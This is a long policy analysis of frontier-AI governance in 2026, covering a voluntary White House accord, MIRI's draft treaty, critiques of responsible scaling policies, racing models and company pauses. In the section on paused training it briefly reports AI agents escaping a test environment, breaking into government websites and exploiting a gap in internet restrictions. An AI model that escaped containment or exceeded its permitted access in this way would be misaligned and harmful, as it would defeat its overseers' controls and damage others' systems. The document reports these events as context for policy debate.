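Only self-policing can work without new legislation, and the US president endorsed it on 29 September 2026. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Donald Trump signed a voluntary accord with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft was one of the seven companies that made the White House commitments of July 2023.

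The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fills one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

- The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It pays particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
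- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet to set common standards and accepted that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The National Law Review points out that the document contains no penalty or certification process, and that no federal agency supervises compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method. The four layers also don't include any level of danger at which a company would have to stop, which makes them weaker than many of the frameworks the signatories had already published.

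Even the pact's promises are loosely worded. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* carries a critique by someone who negotiated binding agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. The critic says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. This is slightly too harsh, since the pact also says the companies "are committed to doing this". But it sets no deadlines or audit standard, so a company could do very little and still claim to have kept its word.

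In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) compares the Accord with the 2023 commitments and asks why anyone should still trust this approach after a summer in which AI agents repeatedly escaped their controls. He notes that neither drug makers nor Boeing may approve their own products. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told him the drafters knew voluntary promises would not be enough, which was why President Biden followed them with an executive order. Sanger sees one advance in 2026, a commitment to embed outside experts who could raise the alarm. The published wording is less specific and mentions only an auditor or evaluator.

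The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more favourable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) sees the Accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and calls it "in many ways a positive step", though he thinks other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

Tom Wheeler, a former US communications regulator, takes the opposing view in the Brookings Institution's *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026). He objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This weakens the external audit in particular, because even an independent auditor can report only on the questions that the company asks. Wheeler does not reject company standards as such. When AI executives proposed a shared system of standards to the G7 governments that summer, Brookings' *G7 should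 accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting it if governments and civil society helped write the standards and somebody could enforce them.

Defenders of self-policing can reply that a regulator can already hold companies to their promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, may act against deceptive and unfair business practices in any industry. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* made this argument about the 2023 commitments, adding that the promised tests and reports would give the agency documents to use as evidence. On 30 September 2026, the day after the signing, the FTC disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. AI Central reports that the agency is examining how they contained their agents and what they disclosed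 about several incidents, and that it plans to demand documents and compel executives to testify.

The investigation is good evidence that the law can reach AI companies even where no AI statute applies. It is weaker evidence about the Accord, which came weeks later, and an investigation may end without any penalty. A deception case also depends on what the company told the public. The agency has a much stronger case if the company broke a promise to run a named test before every release than if it said only that it believed in robust controls. The vagueness that Wheeler and others criticize therefore weakens the best reply to them, and fear of the FTC gives companies another reason to promise less.

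Any agreement to slow development carries antitrust risk, which could extend to the signatories' plan to meet and set standards, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

The government followed the Accord with an inquiry. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy, consult companies and the public, and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. One of its leaders is the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who is investigating some of the signatories and will also help advise on whether to rely on their promises.

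Even Cato does not want to rely on those promises alone. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal law on frontier AI could benefit consumers and industry if it overrides state laws, because differing state rules would be costly and confusing. In November, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw an opening for a light version of such a law. Members of the new Congress wanted strict rules, but the president did not and could veto their bills. Under a light federal law, company standards would replace some binding state rules and the stricter federal rules that Congress might otherwise pass.

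## The case that only an international agreement is enough

A light federal law would bind developers in the United States, and company standards bind only the companies that adopt them. Writers who put a treaty first object that, under either approach, somebody elsewhere can still build the dangerous system. They want governments to agree on a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full draft text, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains the fifteen articles more briefly.

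### One unrestrained developer

The argument for a treaty has three steps:

1. A superintelligence that nobody can control could kill people everywhere, including in countries that had banned it.
2. A company can restrain only itself, and a government can reliably restrain only the developers within its borders.
3. Company promises and national laws therefore leave the danger in place, and only an agreement covering every capable developer can remove it.

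Scher and colleagues roughly estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, they thought the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

The third step is about removing the risk, but a measure can greatly lower a risk without removing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. A national law that made four of them perfectly safe would cut this to 10 percent, a large improvement, although Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. But if each developer had a 90 percent chance, making four of them safe would lower the total only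 from almost 100 percent to 90. The value of lesser measures therefore depends on how likely a typical developer is to fail.

MIRI's researchers think failure is likely. Nobody can read a model's billions or trillions of weights well enough to know what it will do in a new situation, or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues say that regulators and standards bodies do not know how to align advanced AI either. A worldwide licensing system based on today's tests would not satisfy them, because developers could pass the tests and continue their work. They want an agreement that applies everywhere and stops that work.

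They reject a conditional pause for a similar reason. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability, so developers may discover it only after they have trained the model. Governments would then have to control who runs the model as well as who trains new ones, which is more intrusive. Karnofsky's remedy was to start safeguards early, while test results were still some way below the danger level. That works only if abilities do not cross that gap between one test and the next.

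Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, goes further in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, claiming that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat. Scher and colleagues write more cautiously that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Their position is easier to defend, since researchers could use the extra years to work on alignment.

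Miotti does not dismiss national law, however. He praises a bill that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, which would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to champion an international ban. ControlAI has also shared a draft bill with members of Congress from both parties. But Miotti and his allies reject national action that lets development continue. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* criticizes two steps the US government had taken by June 2026 for this reason: voluntary reviews of models before release, and export controls that barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models.

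### What the draft agreement requires

MIRI's draft begins with the United States and China, which would govern by consensus through an Executive Council that other powers could join. A technical body under the council would monitor training, track chips and update the rules. The limits on training count the arithmetic operations that computers perform while producing a model:

- Up to 10²² operations, a developer needs no approval.
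- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it must report its code and data, obtain approval and accept monitoring. The technical body can pause the run.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model.
- For further training of models that already exist, the limit is 10²³.

OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, using more than 10²⁵ operations, over ten times the limit for new models. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train larger successors.

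The draft enforces these limits mainly through chips, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised ones and only a few factories make them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. An owner who stayed just within the limit would therefore need

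10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years of continuous running, to reach the prohibited level. Reaching 10²² operations would take only about a week. Small unregistered clusters could thus do some training that the agreement says officials should monitor, though not the largest runs.

A limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall about threefold each year. After four years they would have fallen 81-fold, so work that takes 16 H100s today would take about a fifth of one, roughly the power of a good home computer. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, though Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills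 for this research, few enough for officials to interview them and protect whistleblowers among them.

Before inspections can work, governments have to find the chips companies already own, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and informants. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the monitored sites, and any member could request an inspection at short notice. The United States and China would also use their own intelligence services to check on each other.

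A government that receives an inquiry about its compliance has five days to respond. If the council confirms a breach, it can order closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Members may impose sanctions themselves if there is credible evidence that someone inside or outside the agreement is trying to build superintelligence. In an emergency, or once other means have failed, they may attack the facilities with cyber or military force. Enforcement is weak when the offender is one of the two founding powers. Since the council acts by consensus, either could apparently block a finding against itself, and the other would have to decide alone whether to use force against a nuclear-armed state.

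Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the agreement the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments would gain powers over researchers that they could abuse. Secret state projects might also defeat the agreement. One of its models, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, probably kept the number of nuclear states down but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting weapons. In MIRI's view, even one such failure would be too many with superintelligence. By that standard, even a good treaty only reduces the risk, so it differs from lesser measures in degree.

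The draft agreement also becomes less useful the longer governments wait to adopt it, because it is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. In a later version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (July 2026) still thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. That same month, employees of frontier developers wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to such automation. If the companies were right, an agreement adopted a year or two later might also have to control the running of existing models.

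MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole text in one step. It suggests that the United States and China start by tracking chips at home and promising not to use AI for attacks such as those on critical infrastructure. They would then warn each other of major training runs and make further voluntary commitments before negotiating binding limits. The final agreement would require each member to have a domestic agency to enforce the research rules. National regulation is therefore part of MIRI's plan, both to prepare for the treaty and to carry it out.

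### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 political leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa and the president of the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list.

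The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to consider founding a body that would write standards, help check compliance and convene governments once AI reaches certain levels of capability. The statement is not binding and does not define those levels.

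This is a much weaker demand than MIRI's, because such an agency could operate for years while developers built ever more capable models. The call is also for companies, governments and an international body to act together, so it treats the three as complements. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed such calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but said the situation urgently needed practical solutions.

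More than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The article summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members to admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept testing and audits. That condition could influence any developer that needs those customers, even without American or Chinese consent. It would do little about a secret military project, the case that worries MIRI most.

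Other supporters of international rules want them to build on what companies have already promised. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including senior staff at frontier developers, called for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. According to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025), their letter says the red lines should build on companies' voluntary commitments and enforce them.

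### Do company policies make continued scaling look responsible?

Some critics believe that company policies are harmful as well as inadequate. Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, wanted all progress towards human-level general AI to stop. They said that when they told politicians and investors this, they often heard that most AI safety experts disagreed and that there was an acceptable way to continue scaling (training ever more capable models). They blamed responsible scaling policies for this response. They argued that many experts privately wanted a halt but publicly promoted these policies, which hid how many supported one. They added that promoters made a moratorium look extreme by calling the policies a "pragmatic middle ground".

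ControlAI campaigned on the same theme that month. A commenter on the essay, who worked for Christiano's research organisation, reported that ControlAI had hired a truck to circle London's Parliament Square displaying the slogan "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control".

Leahy and Alfour's evidence is their own conversations, in which opponents of a halt used company policies as an argument against it. These conversations don't show that any legislator would have supported a halt without those policies. People who already wanted development to continue may have cited the policies because they were a convenient and respectable reason.

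Simeon Campos, who had worked on AI standards in international bodies, described in more detail how the harm might happen. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, he pointed out that dangerous industries normally begin by deciding how much risk is acceptable. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires reactor designs to have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Anthropic's first policy instead called certain failures "unlikely", which could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. Campos expected companies to press governments to adopt a weak version of these policies, and thought officials would struggle to tell it from a strict one because neither contained numbers. He feared that governments would then pass a mild law instead of a strict one and have too little time to correct the mistake.

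He also objected to the name, since "responsible scaling" implies, before any test, that scaling will continue. He proposed calling the policies "voluntary safety commitments" and adding a notice to each that its measures might not be sufficient and that governments should not adopt it as law. He also wanted each policy to link to the rules its authors think would be sufficient. He thought these changes would make the policies more likely to do good. His complaint was mostly about how companies present their policies, whereas Leahy and Alfour saw any endorsement of continued scaling as an obstacle.

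Even if company policies leave an intolerable risk, they could still make a treaty more likely, for instance by giving negotiators tests that both sides already use.

The two claims interact, as can be seen with some invented numbers. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent with no measures, 16 percent with company policies alone and 2 percent with a treaty. If a treaty has a 40 percent chance when there are no policies, the average risk is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 20 = 12.8 percent. If there are policies and the chance of a treaty is p, the average risk is p × 2 + (1 − p) × 16 = 16 − 14p percent. The policies therefore do harm only if they cut the chance of a treaty from 40 percent to below about 23 percent. If a treaty had only a 10 percent chance without policies, the policies would be worth having even if they eliminated that chance, because 16 percent is less than 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.2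 percent. But if company policies do not reduce the risk at all, any reduction they cause in the chance of a treaty makes them harmful. People who think the policies are worthless therefore have good reason to worry about even slight crowding out, though they still need separate evidence that it occurs.

### Delay, partial pauses and saying what is missing

A treaty may take too long. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union spent nine years, on and off, negotiating the 1991 START agreement on nuclear weapons. At that pace, talks begun in late 2026 would end in 2035. They also cite forecasters whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. If the forecasters are right, company policies and national laws may be the only controls in force during the most dangerous years.

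MIRI answers that political will can appear suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for another warning. In their call, the leaders cited AI systems that had recently broken into real-world systems, so alarm did produce a response, though only a non-binding one. Diplomacy is slow, and chips spread and training methods improve every year, so governments also have reason to begin at once. The slow pace is a reason to pursue lesser measures alongside a treaty, but not to postpone the treaty.

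A campaign for a complete halt might also win only the partial pause that Karnofsky feared, with limits on large training runs but none on better chips and methods. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Leahy and Alfour, thought a sufficient pause would be closer to asking Nvidia and its main chip manufacturer to mostly shut down, which would be extremely hard to arrange. MIRI's draft meets the technical objection by covering chips and research. But many scientists would resist the limits on research, and negotiators might drop them while keeping the limit on training. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would after four years match a run of roughly 8 × 10²⁵ today, which is well inside the range that the agreement is supposed to forbid.

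In *RSPs are pauses done right*, an Anthropic employee who had previously worked at MIRI complained that advocates of a pause had no coherent policy, and called good company policies a necessary first step. MIRI has since answered the complaint with a draft of more than fifty pages. Whether company policies are a useful step depends partly on how often legislators can improve on them. A commenter on Campos's post expected opportunities to do so in quick succession as AI became more important to the economy, while Campos expected too little time for revision. The many bills and international appeals in 2026 support the commenter's prediction, but they do not show that earlier company policies made stricter rules easier to pass.

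Supporters of company policies can also say that the policies are not enough, as Karnofsky and Christiano did in October 2023. Christiano replied to Leahy and Alfour that he often said the risk would be lower if the world could build AI later and more slowly, and that he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Leahy and Alfour's essay compared this position to that of someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it seems more achievable. Such a campaign is honest as long as the person does not hide the preference for $20.

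Campos asked Karnofsky to put a statement like his at the top of the post in which ARC, Christiano's research organisation, had presented responsible scaling policies. Campos thought this would make the policies more likely to help. Placement matters because an official may read the main presentation of an idea without seeing a supporter's separate blog post. The companies have since become more open too. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* quotes OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development "when needed".

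Campos suggested a further way to test such statements. A company could promise to adopt measures it considers sufficient if every other large developer accepted them too, with reliable enforcement and government approval under antitrust law. The company would not fall behind by making this promise, because it would take effect only when its rivals were bound too. Governments would also know, before negotiating a treaty, which developers had already agreed to its terms.

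## Whether company commitments survive competition

A promise that takes effect only when every rival is bound by it, like the one Campos proposed, does not put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Most AI commitments so far have to be kept by one company while its competitors remain free to move faster. Whether the company keeps its promise depends on how much it would lose by waiting and how much it would lose by breaking its word.

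### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers each choose between being careful, which means finishing their safety work before release, and going fast. The payoffs below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better. Each cell lists the company's own payoff first and its rival's second.

| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Company goes fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

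Going fast earns the company 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival also goes fast, so it is the better choice whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with 2 when each could have had 3 by being careful. Exchanging promises beforehand would not help, because promises don't change the payoffs in the table.

A large enough penalty makes being careful the better choice. Suppose a company that goes fast loses F, through a fine, lost customers or staff who leave in protest. Its payoff falls to 4 − F against a careful rival and 2 − F against a fast one. Being careful is the better reply to a careful rival when 3 > 4 − F, and to a fast rival when 1 > 2 − F, so F must be greater than 1 in both cases. The penalty must be larger if some breaches go unnoticed. If outsiders notice only one breach in four, a company expects to lose only F/4,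 so F must be greater than 4.

Promises can sometimes last without an outside penalty if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each stays careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast for good. A company that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, honesty pays when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + 2d/(1 − d),

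which simplifies to d ≥ 1/2. The companies must therefore be able to see what the other is doing and must care enough about later rounds. A developer that expects the next model to decide the whole race cares little about them, so cooperation may fail just when the stakes are highest.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models a race in which developers choose whether to make safety commitments as well as whether to work safely. Safe work costs money and proceeds at speed 1, while cutting corners allows a higher speed, s. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a developer that cut corners has probability r of losing everything in a disaster. Over time, developers copy the most profitable strategies.

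When the prize is much larger than the other costs, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if r > 1 − 1/s. But safe work spreads without help only if r > 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from any safe one it meets. With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When r is between the two thresholds, both developers would be better off working safely, but unsafe work takes over, as in the table above. When r is below 33 percent, racing is the better outcome in the model.

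A regulator that punished all unsafe work would also suppress racing when r is below 33 percent, and it cannot know r early in a technology's life. Han and colleagues would punish only developers that promised to be safe and then cut corners. Either the betrayed partner or an outside institution would impose the punishment, which slows the offender down. Developers have a reason to sign because signatories work safely only with one another. A company that refuses to sign faces a rival that is also racing, so it cannot exploit a rival's caution.

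With this arrangement, when the risk is low, most developers in the model race and refuse to sign. Over much of the range in which racing hurts both developers, the most common type signs, keeps its word and punishes cheats. But if punishing a cheat slows the punisher down as much as the cheat, some developers sign and cut corners anyway. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary promises need some form of enforcement to be effective.

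The case for leaving non-signatories alone is weaker for frontier AI. In the model, a reckless developer that causes a disaster loses its winnings, but nobody else is harmed. An AI catastrophe could kill people who had no part in the race, so racing would be harmful at much lower levels of risk than in the model.

### Promises to the White House

The eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 set no penalty for breaking them. They included testing by outside experts, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the 16 signatories had carried out the commitments by the end of 2024. They divided the text into 30 yes-or-no items, and two team members independently scored every company on each item. The two agreed on about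 three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

Wang and colleagues put the average score at 54 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. The second-lowest average was 34 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Companies did best on labelling AI-made images and sound, at 92 percent, partly because those that make no such products got the points automatically.

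A company scored a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company might have protected its model weights well but kept the details private for security reasons. The low scores are therefore better evidence that outsiders could not check the promises than that companies broke them. That is still a serious weakness, because companies face no penalty for breaches that nobody can detect.

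High scores do not show that the promises changed anything, either. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's practices fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps to sell the models. None of the commitments named a test result that would oblige a company to hold a model back, so the scores are little evidence of whether companies keep promises that hurt their business.

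### Anthropic's promise to pause

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a promise that could be expensive to keep, a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 included measures to prevent models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined.

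Anthropic's policy allowed exceptions from the start. According to GovAI, the 2023 text let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, went further by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

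The policy worked fairly well while its demands were manageable. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the current policy, argues in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the RSP. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a publicly declared goal made it harder to postpone. Competition may also have spread the idea, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP.

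The next levels would have been far more demanding, and people at Anthropic generally understood them to require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or accepting restrictions that would slow the company about as much. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found the highest standard of weight security "currently not possible" and expected that achieving it would require help from national security agencies.

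Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general commitment to pause. Besides the worry that less careful rivals would set the pace, Anthropic and Karnofsky gave three main reasons:

- Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would prompt them to act, but US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
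- The thresholds proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and stronger models were available by the time it ended.
- The old policy rewarded the company for not finding danger. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop work. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models fell short of them, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements.

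The last reason points to a flaw in any conditional pause that a company administers itself. The company hurts itself by reporting bad news about its own model, while one that tests less thoroughly may never have any to report. Outside evaluators would reduce this problem if they could choose the tests and the company could not overrule their findings.

Karnofsky also writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He did not believe such a policy would make any frontier developer stop or slow significantly on its own, so he thought it better to say so early. He expected people to see a pause by one company as crying wolf while the evidence remained ambiguous. He preferred ambitious goals that staff could reach, just as a runner may do better aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

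He denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, the usual name for the game in the table. He argues that some developers not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. But this is also true in the game, where a company gains most when only its rival is careful. The game fits badly only if some company prefers a race to everyone being careful, perhaps because it is behind and needs the race to catch up. That company would refuse a mutual promise even if it trusted everyone to keep it, though a large enough penalty could still restrain it.

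Two GovAI authors disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but became more positive about it. They thought a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have moved governments to act, while a published report admitting unacceptable risk would not have the same effect if the company released the model anyway. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. They argued that if Anthropic believes one company cannot solve the problem, it should press harder for regulation. They added that it could have made less demanding commitments without conditions, such as a minimum level of spending on safety. They still preferred that Anthropic openly weaken its commitments rather than leave in place a promise it would not keep.

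Anthropic thus kept the less demanding parts of its policy and withdrew the most demanding one before it had to meet it. The race game predicts this when the only penalty for breaking a promise is a loss of trust. But the case is not a clean test of competition, because some of the safeguards did not yet exist and nobody could say with confidence when a model had crossed a threshold. A company with no rivals would face the same difficulties, but it could wait until researchers had solved them.

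Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, most recently on 8 July 2026. The strongest safeguards now appear as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to follow them when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. It will also try to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. These promises resemble those of the signatories in Han and colleagues' model, who are careful only with others who have signed, except that here nobody punishes a company that cheats.

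The new policy also relies on a published roadmap of goals, which Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an in-house method that was at least as good as all the outside testers it pays at getting past its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view of achievable goals, although Anthropic both set the target and judged the result. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the roadmap now includes a policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed.

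### Companies that paused anyway

Karnofsky predicted in February that no frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. By the end of November, OpenAI had paused training twice and Anthropic had delayed it once.

| | What the company held back | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Frontier training | An unreleased model escaped its test environment | Two weeks |
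| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A series of security breaches by AI agents | Unclear in early December |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of new frontier models, and early training of the next one | No incident, according to Anthropic | Six weeks for training |

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety during the August pause, which Axios said would last two weeks. In September the trigger was again a failure of control. Webtekno's Turkish report *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* lists unauthorised access to government websites and an agent that exploited a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot.

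Such incidents change the payoffs. A company whose agents have just broken into other people's systems can expect attention from investigators, customers and its own staff. If it continues without fixing the fault, it risks another breach and a much worse reaction. In the game, F rises above 1, and being careful becomes the selfish choice as well. OpenAI may therefore have stopped at least partly out of self-interest. It may also have been short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that earlier in September the company had closed its $200 subscription to new customers because its latest model was using so much capacity. Pausing some training could have eased the shortage, though OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position.

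Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company moved the start of early training from November to January so it could transfer employees to safety work and set up computers that better protect model weights. Amodei called the step proactive and admitted to "costly delays". He announced it 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors had an obvious interest in speed.

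Amodei also had a political reason for the delay. He presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as a demonstration of its belief in the law he was proposing, which would also bind his competitors. A short delay may be worth accepting to make that proposal more credible. The RSP may have played a part too, if the Romanian report is right that Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. But the policy requires a delay only when the company has clear evidence of a lead. Looking at Anthropic's wider record, Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no real choice.

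The delays were also short where their length is known. Anthropic's lasts six weeks, whereas Karnofsky thought that keeping the old promise might have meant stopping for years. Both companies decided when to stop after seeing the circumstances, so they could also decide when to start again. The 2026 pauses refute the claim that competition makes all restraint impossible, but they do not show that a company would keep a promise made in advance if doing so delayed it by a year or more.

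To keep restraining themselves, companies also need to see what their rivals do. In an essay summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI's leaders wrote on 30 November that they often make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They proposed shared thresholds at which a company must show that its safeguards are sufficient before going further. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But according to Webtekno, OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code, and the essay does not propose anyone to enforce the thresholds.

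### Chemicals and nuclear power

Two older industries each adopted joint safety rules after a disaster damaged the reputations of all their members. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By the end of the decade, the main US chemical trade association required its members to follow Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and community relations. The association did not require independent checks for more than ten years.

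King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the toxic emissions data that US plants must report to the government to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. They found that companies that polluted more than others in the same type of business were more likely to join. Members cut their emissions no faster than non-members, and if anything more slowly. They concluded that without sanctions, a company can benefit from a programme's reputation while leaving the work to others.

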